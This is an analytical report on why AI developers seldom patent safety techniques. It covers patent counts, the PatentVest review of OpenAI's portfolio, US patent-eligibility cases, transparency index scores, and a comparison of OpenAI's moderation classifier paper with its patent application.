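According to IFI Claims' *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from a patent data company, OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025, Anthropic filed 7 and the Chinese company Alibaba filed 4. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI held no AI patents. Google filed 671, about twenty times as many as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Google is a much larger company and its total covers every kind of AI, so the figure doesn't show that it patents a larger share of what it discovers.

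IFI Claims published its count for 2025 in July 2026, when most new inventions filed in 2025 were still within the 18-month confidentiality period. The count therefore either mainly covers applications that became public in 2025 or is incomplete. Either way, it probably reflects what developers were inventing in 2023 and 2024.

WIPO reported in its 2026 update on generative AI that the number of patent families published doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. A patent family is all the applications in different countries for one invention. Google had 1,083 families from 2014 to 2025, more than any other US company. OpenAI had 35 filings in late 2025, mostly on features of its products, and WIPO infers that it still relies mainly on trade secrets and moving quickly.

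The Japanese investment company SoftBank owns the most patent families in WIPO's ranking, with 2,985. It filed nearly all of them in 2023. SoftBank was not doing more AI research than Google that year, so the ranking reflects companies' decisions to file at least as much as their inventiveness. A company with no patents may still share its work openly. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights and has described many of its training methods in papers.

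### What OpenAI has patented

For *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), the patent analysis firm PatentVest read every patent and published application that OpenAI owned in July 2026, and found 69. OpenAI had filed 49 of these itself, none before mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 by buying a chip designer and a database company. PatentVest calls them 69 families, but it often lists the US, European and international versions of one invention separately. It estimates that they describe only about 35 distinct inventions.

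Most of the 49 patents cover things that customers can see, including ChatGPT's memory, its document editor, a timeline for directing generated videos, and the 50% discount for customers who send the same text repeatedly. PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. It reports no patents on the architecture of OpenAI's models, the methods used for their initial training, or alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developer intends.

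But three of the patents on PatentVest's own list deal with safety:

- The first covers a classifier that flags sexual, hateful and violent text and material about self-harm. To build it, OpenAI repeatedly cleans the training data and retrains the classifier until the results settle down.
- Another covers a program that removes personal information. A large model learns to distinguish, for example, a name in a news story from a name in a medical record, and then passes this skill on to a smaller and cheaper model.
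- The third covers a platform on which customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, and includes an automated check that each version complies with OpenAI's policies before release.

The contradiction is mostly about definitions. PatentVest seems to mean methods that change the main model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The classifier, the personal-data remover and the policy checker are separate programs that operate around that model. All three are still safety techniques, and the classifier closely resembles Developer A's. PatentVest also says, more cautiously, that the portfolio contains "almost nothing on safety and alignment". Only 2 of the 49, those for the classifier and the personal-data remover, are mainly about safety.

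Some patents on other subjects also include safety features. Several filings describe an agent that operates a computer by taking screenshots and sending clicks to whatever program is open. Before each action, a safety layer checks the agent's description of the action and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

PatentVest's rule about visible features doesn't fit all of this. Customers can't see how OpenAI cleans the training data for its classifier, or how the method in another patent trains an agent on videos of people using computers. In that method, a small model first learns to infer from the frames before and after which key or mouse button the person pressed. It then labels a huge collection of ordinary internet videos, and a second model learns from the labels.

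OpenAI had described essentially the same method in a June 2022 paper about playing Minecraft, and applied for the patent in April 2023, within the one-year grace period in US law. OpenAI's papers prevent it from patenting what they describe only after that year is over, so PatentVest's claim that they permanently prevent it is too absolute. It may be more accurate to say that OpenAI patents methods it has built into products it sells, whether or not outsiders can see those methods, but not the training methods behind its main models.

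This summary holds only for older work, because almost everything OpenAI has filed since early 2025 was still confidential when PatentVest looked. PatentVest also read the specifications, which describe the inventions, without reading the claims, so it can't say exactly what the patents forbid.

Anthropic has filed even fewer patent applications. PatentVest attributes about 17 patent families to it, but Anthropic seems to have bought nearly all of them, mostly from IBM. The only one it clearly filed itself covers an agent that operates software. IFI Claims' figure of seven applications may include follow-ups to the patents Anthropic bought.

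Anthropic's best-known safety filter is an example of why the delay matters. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests. In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If Anthropic had applied for a patent on the day of publication, the application would have become public only around July 2026, as PatentVest was finishing its analysis.

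### Google and the Chinese companies

Google and the large Chinese companies file so many patent applications that they could easily own more safety patents than OpenAI and Anthropic. The published totals can't confirm this because WIPO sorts generative AI patents by type of model and type of output, such as text, images or molecules, and has no category for safety.

Google, unlike OpenAI, has patented basic training methods. It has a patent on dropout, a standard way to stop a neural network from memorising its training data, and patents on parts of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Developers everywhere use both, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, has said that probably nobody pays Google for the transformer.

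China produced more than 43,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. Tencent, Baidu and the insurer Ping An are among the largest owners, and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group has 353 families. Chinese applicants mostly file only in China. Patents filed only there don't restrict developers in other countries, but anyone who reads Chinese can learn from them.

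Counting the safety patents among them would require reading the claims, because a keyword search wouldn't separate safety from censorship. Chinese rules require public AI services to block politically forbidden content, so many patents on "safe" output probably describe censorship. Some of those filters might well also stop a user from making a weapon, and someone would have to decide which ones do.

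### Why training methods stay out of the patent system

Suppose Developer A patents a way of training a model to resist attempts to trick it, and Developer B starts using the method. A may notice that B's model has become harder to trick, but B could have done that in many other ways. Before a court will let A demand B's internal records, A needs enough evidence for a plausible accusation. It might get some from a former employee of B, or from something B has published. Without such evidence, A can't tell whether B is copying the method, which A's patent explained to everyone.

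B could also train its model abroad. A company generally infringes a US process patent only if it carries out every step in the United States. US law forbids importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court held that the ban covers physical goods, not information. A model's weights are probably information, so the ban probably doesn't cover them.

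A patent on a visible feature has neither problem. If B copies A's document editor, A can see this by opening B's product, and B has to offer the copy to American customers to make money from it. This explains much of the pattern PatentVest found.

If developers started enforcing patents on training methods, they might publish less. A developer's own technical report would be the best evidence for a patent holder suing it, so its lawyers would want the report to be vaguer. Developers seem not to worry much about this at present, because hardly any of them sue. PatentVest found no patent lawsuit started by OpenAI, which has also promised to use its patents only defensively.

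Slow examination is a weaker explanation. The average application takes more than two years, by which time a developer may have replaced the method several times. But the patent office offers faster examination for an extra fee, and Anthropic's patent on operating software took less than 17 months from its first filing to grant. Some methods also stay in use for years, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was still widely used eight years after researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017. The delay is a good reason not to patent a minor improvement to a filter, but it wouldn't have deterred a company that wanted to own reinforcement learning from human feedback.

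That paper is part of the explanation, because it is prior art and nobody can now patent the basic method. The same is true of Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. Later inventors can patent only improvements on these methods, and an examiner may find the improvements obvious. PatentVest notes that in its filings on text editing and image generation, OpenAI sometimes has to explain how its inventions differ from work it had already published.

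### Whether a safety technique is eligible for a patent

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and it is often hard to tell whether a piece of software is more than an abstract idea. The leading case is *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), about patents on using a computer as a go-between to ensure that both sides of a financial trade keep their promises. The Supreme Court used a two-step test. A judge first decides whether the patent's claims are directed to an abstract idea. If they are, the judge looks for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claims more than an instruction to apply the idea. The Court held the patents invalid because using a go-between was an old idea and using an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

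The effect of this test has varied with the patent office's instructions to examiners. Economists at the office found that in the 18 months after *Alice*, examiners in the affected fields became 31% more likely to begin with an eligibility rejection. In the year after the office issued new guidance in 2019, such rejections became about 25% less likely.

Two appeals court decisions from 2016 concern filters similar to A's classifier. In *Intellectual Ventures v. Symantec*, the court rejected a patent on filtering email, which it compared to a person throwing away junk mail unopened. In *Bascom v. AT&T*, the court agreed that filtering internet content is an abstract idea but refused to dismiss the case, because the filter ran on a remote server with separate settings for each user and this arrangement might be inventive.

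The same court first considered machine learning directly in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive's patents used machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes to broadcast in which areas. Recentive admitted that it had not invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that its models improved as they received new data. The court replied that all machine learning works this way. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent, but left open the possibility that improvements to machine learning itself could be.

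*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) concerned DeepMind's application to patent a method of training neural networks. A network often forgets earlier tasks when it learns a new one, and the method protects the parts of the network that matter most for the earlier tasks. A panel of the patent office's appeal board rejected the claims as abstract. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director overturned the rejection because the method improves how the model itself works and lets one system do the job of several. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners and, in December 2025, told them how to apply it.

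DeepMind still didn't get its patent, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the invention was obvious. DeepMind researchers had published the method in 2017, and the argument over the application had lasted more than eight years.

Under the two 2025 decisions, some safety techniques seem easier to patent than others. If A's application says little more than that it trained an ordinary classifier on dangerous requests, such as questions about nerve agents, it would probably resemble the patents in *Recentive*, which applied ordinary machine learning to television schedules. A has a better chance if it changed the training process to solve a technical problem. For example, customers who train a model further on their own data can accidentally make it lose its safety training. A method that prevented this would be very close to the one in *Desjardins*.

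Tests for dangerous behaviour are probably the hardest to patent. Courts have often treated collecting information, analysing it and reporting the result as an abstract idea, which can't be patented, even when the information is new and useful. A test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon may fall into this category.

Europe has a different rule with a similar effect. The European Patent Office accepts AI methods that serve a technical purpose, but under its guidelines, classifying text purely by its content doesn't count as one. A developer applying there would do better to describe its classifier as protecting a computer system than as judging what people write.

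US courts don't have to follow the patent office, so a patent granted under *Desjardins* could still fail if B challenged it. This risk discourages patenting, but it can't fully explain the missing patents, because OpenAI and DeepMind both applied for patents on training methods while the law was unclear. OpenAI has also obtained a patent on its personal-data remover.

### What companies publish

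If developers patented little but published a lot, other developers might still learn most of what they needed. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues released a study of how often AI companies publish. The Roughly Daily blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces much of the journal *Science*'s report on the study.

The study covers all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. The researchers counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none, and together the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI, a company of about 4,500 employees, received nearly 40%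 of all the citations, but only eight people there had five or more qualifying papers.

This shows that most AI start-ups take little part in ordinary scientific publishing, but it is a poor measure of what frontier developers reveal. The study leaves out Google, one of the largest publishers of AI research, because it isn't a start-up. Many of the 317 companies build products using other companies' models and may have few discoveries to report. The researchers also excluded blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, calls the move to these formats the "blogification" of research. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its own websites, so excluding these formats probably matters more for safety than for most other subjects.

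The study doesn't distinguish safety research from other work, but some developers do in their stated policies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in general, while sharing safety research would become more important. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety, but published a long account of the risks it had tested for. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

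Until recently, Google DeepMind published more freely than either. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to share ideas competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad.

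Holding back a competitive idea for six months mostly delays capability insights, and a patent application normally stays confidential three times as long. But a result that makes Gemini look bad may be the safety finding that other developers most need. One person told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that it doesn't block papers on security weaknesses and regularly publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

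### Safety and capability disclosure compared

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets readers compare what companies disclose about safety with what they disclose about building their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies could dispute the results.

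The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change in what companies disclose. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers made several stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline in transparency is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report on themselves also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

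The scores for separate subjects are more useful here than the average. They show the percentage of questions on each subject that a company answered adequately:

| Company | Sources of training data | Computing power | Model design | Risks | Safety measures | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
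| Google | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much more about safety than about how they build their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released the weights of the models in the table, do the reverse. Anyone who downloads a model can see its design, so these companies lose little by describing it. Even they tend to keep their training data secret. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data.

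A developer with hosted models and a policy like Anthropic's therefore comes close to what supporters of secrecy recommend, which is to share safety work and withhold capability insights. But a high score for safety measures doesn't mean that B could copy them, because a company can earn points by listing its precautions and the risks they address. Wan and colleagues found no company that had published enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests of those precautions.

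Developers are also much readier to publish results about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies reported their models' results on ability tests, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that high test scores help to sell a model, while information about its risks could be used against the company in court.

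More recent evidence suggests that legal deadlines have led companies to publish more about how they manage risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and European Union approached. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, also says the frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits and don't always specify who makes the decisions. B could learn from them when A would delay a release, but they would be little help in building a classifier like A's.

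It is much harder to tell whether developers now publish less safety research. In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked for every paper by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI safely. They found 80 between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than three a month for the three companies combined. Without a later count using the same definitions, there is no reliable way to measure a trend.

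Google DeepMind kept publishing on safety after it introduced the embargo. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, it released a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of very capable AI. A few months later, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write a paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. Publication on how to build frontier models has probably fallen considerably, while publication on safety seems to have held up better.

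Outsiders see only the safety papers that developers publish, so they could miss growth in unpublished research even when the number of papers is rising. For example, if a developer that published half of its safety projects doubled its research and halved the share it published, its number of papers would stay the same while its unpublished work tripled.

### What would show whether friendlier patent rules matter

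*Desjardins* created a rough experiment by making improvements in training easier to patent in the United States without changing the law elsewhere. The patent office made the decision binding in November 2025, so applications influenced by it should start to appear around May 2027. Researchers could then check whether safety techniques make up a larger share of each developer's US applications than before. They would need to read the claims, because a patent on an agent or chatbot may include a safety feature without being about safety.

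An increase in the number of patents would prove little by itself, because OpenAI could have another reason to file more. It confidentially filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and PatentVest expects that shareholders may press it to own more patents. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's safety patents increased faster than its other patents, and if the same happened at Google, which has been a public company for years. Researchers could also compare US filings with European ones for the same period.

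The developers' own records would be better still. Large companies usually ask employees to report possible inventions, and lawyers then decide whether to apply for a patent, publish or do neither. An auditor could record what happened to each safety technique that a developer's employees reported in one year, and why. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked similar questions in a 1994 survey of almost 1,500 American industrial laboratories. Managers in most industries considered secrecy and being first to market more effective than patents. Their reasons for not patenting included how easily others could design around a patent and the information it would disclose.

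A record of why A's lawyers rejected patents would show which rule change might help. If they mostly expected a court to find the methods too abstract to patent, clearer eligibility rules could lead developers to disclose more safety techniques. Those rules would make little difference if the lawyers had mostly decided that A could never detect copying by B, unless A also had a way to find out what B was running on its servers.

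## How much other developers can learn from a patent

If clearer eligibility rules persuaded Developer A to apply for a patent on its classifier, Developer B could read the application, but it might not help B build anything. Studies of patents in general suggest that publishing them spreads technical knowledge, most clearly in chemistry and medicine. Readers seem to learn much less from software patents, because courts let applicants describe what a program does without supplying its code. They may learn even less from machine learning patents, since a learned system depends heavily on data that the applicant can usually keep secret.

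### What happened when patents became public sooner

The best evidence that people learn from patents comes from the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, which introduced the 18-month publication rule for applications filed from late November 2000. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the law made US patents public about a year and a half earlier.

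Hegde and colleagues compare each US application with its European "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. That office had always published at 18 months, so the law changed nothing for the twin. If an invention attracted more attention for some unrelated reason, both twins should gain, so a gain for the US twin alone is likely due to earlier publication. Just comparing patents from before and after the law would prove little, because the internet was spreading and the technology boom was ending in the same years.

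An earlier version of the paper, by Hegde and colleagues (2022), covers 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. After the law, later patents cited the US applications 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Companies didn't cite their own patents significantly more, which is what one would expect if outsiders were the ones learning something new. The effect was larger in fields where applicants often opted out of early publication, presumably because secrecy matters more there. AI is probably such a field, so if developers filed AI patents, competitors might learn more from them than from the average patent.

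The law also seems to have reduced duplicated research. Patents that had been very similar to one another became less so, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Both changes are consistent with inventors seeing competitors' applications early enough to work on something else. Publicly listed firms that had faced long waits for patents in their fields, and so gained the most early information, increased their spending on research and development. A firm whose wait had been one standard deviation longer, or about 16 months, spent 4% more on it.

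Hegde and colleagues found no sign that early publication harmed inventors or slowed the flow of inventions. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose it because they expected both. US patenting rose by about 6%, although applicants who filed only in the US could still opt out of early publication.

Citations are an imperfect measure of learning. Applicants must tell the US patent office about relevant patents they know of, and examiners add others, so earlier publication gives lawyers and examiners more to cite even if no engineer reads the patents. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared applications filed just before and just after the law took effect, and found that publishing a year earlier raised citations by 12%. Citations grew about twice as much in patents filed through specialised patent attorney firms as in others. Baruffaldi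 and Simeth see these firms as brokers that find useful knowledge for their clients, but more thorough searches by the lawyers could also produce this result. The changes in research spending are harder to explain by more thorough searches.

Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that the additional citations came slightly more often from inventors in closely related fields. They conclude that early publication mostly helps people who already follow a subject and know enough to use what they read. This is good news for B, which has a safety team working on the same problem. A hospital or a small software company that wants a safer chatbot would probably gain less.

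Earlier publication also helps companies sell their ideas. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, by Hegde and Luo, studied biomedical licensing deals before and after the same law took effect. Under the law, deals were signed about ten months sooner, and inventors became much more likely to license an invention shortly after the patent office published the application, without waiting for the grant. This supports the argument that patents ease Arrow's paradox, though a drug company can judge a published molecule more easily than B could judge a published filter.

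Two historical studies do not rely on the 1999 law. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) examines the libraries that the US patent office opened around the country from 1975. Before the internet, these were among the few places where an inventor could look through patents. After a library opened, patenting nearby rose by 8 to 20% relative to similar areas, and local inventors drew more on ideas from elsewhere. The effect disappeared once people could read patents online.

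*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) comes closest to comparing a patent with a secret. During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them on radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Gross found that the orders kept these technologies out of public view but slowed later inventions that would have built on them. Companies under the orders also shifted their patenting to other fields until at least 1960. However, the orders also stopped inventors from selling or discussing their work. A company that keeps a trade secret can still sell products based on it, so voluntary secrecy probably does less damage.

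### What engineers say about patents

Patents do less well in surveys that ask engineers where they learn things. *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* (Chien, 2016) reviews several of these. In a 1987 survey of 650 American firms, patents came sixth out of seven sources of information about competitors' technology, behind licensing, hiring and reverse engineering. Small British firms ranked them eighth out of nine. In a survey of manufacturers in the 1990s, American firms ranked patents third, well behind publications and informal conversation, while Japanese firms considered them the most useful source.

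The Japanese result suggests that the low rankings may not be permanent. When the survey took place, Japan published applications after 18 months while the United States waited until grant, so Japanese engineers were reading newer material. Chien suggests the difference also arose because Japan granted patents on fewer inventions, which left readers free to use more of what they read. These surveys also predate free online patent databases, though the internet has made papers, talks and code easier to find as well.

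Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, published a survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers in 2012. Only 38% of those who had read patents thought they could reproduce the invention described. The enablement requirement holds every patent to roughly this standard, so the figure reflects poorly on the patent system. But Ouellette asked for readers' opinions and did not have them try to reproduce the inventions. A patent can also be useful without being a complete recipe, and most of those who had read patents for technical reasons said they had found something useful.

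Patents are hard to learn from partly because lawyers write them for courts. Chien quotes one that describes a slice of bread as "a first bread layer". PatentVest notes that many of OpenAI's patents never mention ChatGPT or a large language model and refer instead to a "generative response engine". An engineer at another developer who searched for the usual terms could miss them.

American law also gives engineers a reason not to read patents. A court can triple the damages if a company infringed a patent deliberately, and it is more likely to find the infringement deliberate if there is proof that the company knew about the patent. Many companies therefore tell their engineers not to read patents. But in a 2017 survey that compared several fields, Ouellette found that few researchers avoided patents for fear of legal liability. The survey may understate the problem at a large AI developer,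 where lawyers have more influence over what engineers read than they do at a university.

### Why chemistry patents teach more

Ouellette's 2017 survey found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry look to patents for technical information more than those in other fields. In a study reported by Chien, inventors in the United States, Europe and Asia said that having patents available to read had saved them about 12 hours on average. The average was 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communication.

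A chemist who invents a molecule can draw its structure, and anyone with the right equipment can make it and check that it is the same substance. A written description may not be enough for someone else to recreate a living cell, so a biologist can also deposit a sample with a recognised collection, which supplies it to other researchers once the patent is granted.

Courts also demand more detail in these fields because small changes can have unexpected effects. Chien's article gives the example of an inventor who added salt to plastic fishing lures, a step others in the industry avoided because the mixture could explode. An inventor of a new DNA molecule generally has to disclose its sequence. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down patent claims that covered every antibody able to lower cholesterol in a certain way, potentially millions. Amgen had disclosed the exact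 make-up of 26 and left readers to find the others by trial and error.

Timing also affects how much competitors can learn from a patent. A company usually patents a drug years before regulators let anyone sell it, so the patent may long be the most detailed information competitors can get. Software companies, however, often release a product long before the patent office publishes their application.

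Even in medicine, a patent can identify a product well but be weak evidence that it works. Sherkow (2017), in *Patent Law's Reproducibility Paradox*, argues that drug companies file early, on weak evidence, because patent law penalises delay. Later research contradicted or weakened some of the claims behind each of Sherkow's four examples, the bestselling drugs Prempro, Xigris, Plavix and Avastin. A patent application for a safety filter could have the same weakness, because the examiner checks whether the method is new and the description seems adequate, but doesn't attack the filter to see how much gets through.

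### Why software patents can leave so much out

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court twice rejected patents on what it considered mathematical formulas run on a computer, and early software companies mostly relied on secrecy and copyright instead. Competitors learned little from either. Copyright covers a program's text, not the method behind it, and a company that registers a program can send the Copyright Office a small part of the source code with any trade secrets blacked out.

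In the 1990s, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, became much more willing to accept software patents. Bessen and Hunt found in *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (2007) that software patents had grown to about 15% of all US patents. Software publishers owned only 5% of them, and most belonged to large manufacturers in industries such as electronics, where companies collect patents to bargain with one another. Start-ups were even less interested. In the 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey, about two-thirds of the software companies neither had a patent nor were seeking one, and they considered patents one of the least effective ways to stay ahead of competitors. In 2014, the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice* made many software patents easier to defeat, but companies continued to obtain them in large numbers.

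Software developed quickly in all of these periods, and programmers learned from shared code, published papers and former employees of other companies. It would be hard to show that they learned noticeably more when patents were easiest to get.

The reason may be that the courts required applicants to reveal little. In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint* (1990), the patent covered a computer terminal for entering data but didn't include the software that ran it. A lower court held that the description was inadequate, but the Federal Circuit disagreed because a skilled programmer who knew what the software had to do could write it without unreasonable effort. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), about a patent on medical scanners, the same court held that an inventor can generally satisfy the disclosure rules by describing what the software does, without providing flow charts or source code.

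Patent law also requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, which could have closed part of this gap. But since 2011, defendants have been unable to defeat a patent by showing that the inventor withheld the best version. The patent office also does not often object that applicants explain too little. This was the second least common reason for rejecting data processing applications, according to one study that Chien cites.

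The reasoning in *Northern Telecom* makes sense for an ordinary program. If a patent explains how to sort a list of names, a programmer can write the code in an afternoon, and an AI model can do so in seconds. A classifier is different because writing the program that trains it may be the easy part. B also needs thousands of examples, people to decide which ones are dangerous, and many trial runs to find settings that work. In a patent application, the phrase "train a neural network on labelled requests" describes the software's function well but leaves B with nearly all of this work.

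In decision T 161/18 (2020), a board of appeal at the European Patent Office upheld the refusal of an application that used a neural network to estimate blood pressure in the aorta from measurements elsewhere in the body. The applicant had said only that the training data should come from patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board held that a skilled reader needed to know which data were suitable. US courts haven't set out a comparable rule for training data, although *Amgen* might help a challenger if an AI developer claimed far more than it had taught.

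### One filter in a patent application and a paper

OpenAI applied for a patent on its content filter and also published a paper about it, which allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of disclosure. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for customers who build products on OpenAI's models.

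US2024362421A1, the application for the classifier on PatentVest's list, almost certainly covers the system in the paper or a close successor. PatentVest links it to the Moderation endpoint, and its summary matches the paper on the kinds of content and the loop of cleaning and retraining. The application and the paper both deal with an unusual failure, in which the classifier reacts to a single loaded word and ignores the rest of the sentence.

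Markov and colleagues give the phrase "all immigrants" as an example of this failure. It appeared in 21 of their training examples, 17 of which were hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase alone as hate. To find such mistakes, they took texts that the classifier had flagged and deleted pieces until its score fell below 0.8, which showed them the words it had relied on. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to about 16. Around 97% of the remaining fragments were signs of unsafe text, and the team examined the rest by hand.

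The paper is similarly specific about how to find training examples. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary use, and only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. A company that labelled messages at random would pay people to read thousands of harmless ones. OpenAI therefore ran its current classifier over many real messages and chose some at random, some that scored highly, and some with scores close to 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. People labelled these messages, and the team retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process.

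To test this method, the researchers started with 6,000 public examples and, in each of three rounds, chose about 2,000 messages from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the messages chosen this way contained something undesirable, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm, the method found roughly 20 times as many as random selection did. B could copy this procedure from the paper, and it needs so few labels that cost would hardly matter.

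The table shows how much of the system B could rebuild:

| Part of the system | What the paper gives | What B must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Definitions of five kinds of content, some with levels of severity | Full instructions for the people who label examples |
| First examples | A template for having GPT-3 write artificial ones | A language model and more templates |
| Choice of real messages | The three selection methods and how to balance them | Messages from its own users |
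| Checks on the labels | How many to audit, how to score them and when to relabel | Trained labellers and auditors |
| Classifier | The design of its final layers and the main training settings | A pre-trained model to start from, and a decision about its size |
| Tests | Scores and a labelled set of public text | A test set that resembles its own traffic |

The paper also gives a good idea of how much the missing messages matter. Markov and colleagues measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a classifier both for catching harmful text and for avoiding false alarms. They trained one version on about 90,000 public examples, another with 69,000 artificial examples added, and a third with 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own users as well:

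| Type of content | Public examples only | With artificial examples | With real user messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Violent | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Sexual | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The researchers tried to make up for missing data with a more sophisticated training method. They trained a second component to distinguish public text from user messages, and trained the classifier to represent both in a way that makes them hard to tell apart, so that what it learns from public text also applies to user messages. This raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28 when only public examples were available, but by only 0.01 when real messages were available. On hateful and violent text, the method slightly reduced performance.

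If OpenAI had patented the sophisticated method and kept the messages secret, it would have disclosed the less valuable part. B is better placed than most readers of the patent because it runs a hosted model and has its own users' messages to label. A university or a company that offers only open-weight models could follow the same instructions and get a much worse filter.

The application may contain many of the same details, since lawyers often base a specification on the inventors' own paper. But PatentVest found that OpenAI's patents generally assert improvements without giving measurements, and named only the one on speech recognition as thoroughly supported by figures. The moderation application therefore probably has less of the experimental evidence B would need to judge which steps are worth the effort. From the parts that PatentVest describes, B would learn the outline of the loop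 and that a classifier can give too much weight to single words. B would still have to work out how to choose messages, how many labels to buy and when to stop.

The paper also reports weaknesses that OpenAI had not fully repaired. An earlier version of the classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful. The later version was still poor at recognising deliberate misspellings, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. This incident knowledge would help B decide what to test in its own filter. OpenAI could have left it out of a patent application, except where it needed to explain a repair.

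The patent office published the application in late 2024, more than two years after the paper came out in August 2022. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a replacement based on GPT-4o in September of that year, so anyone who waited for the application would have learned about a filter that OpenAI was already retiring. The dates also suggest that OpenAI filed in 2023, after publishing the paper, so the pending application is unlikely to have made it comfortable with publishing.

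OpenAI has also spread the benefits of its filters without teaching others how to build them. According to OpenAI's *new and improved content moderation tooling*, developers who build on its models can use the endpoint for free. It has released moderation models whose weights anyone can download and run. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3% on an internal OpenAI test of applying several policies at once, against 43.2% for the larger GPT-5. However, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. B could download one of the released models and have a working filter straight away, but it would need the labelled examples, or its own equivalent, to build one of those classifiers.

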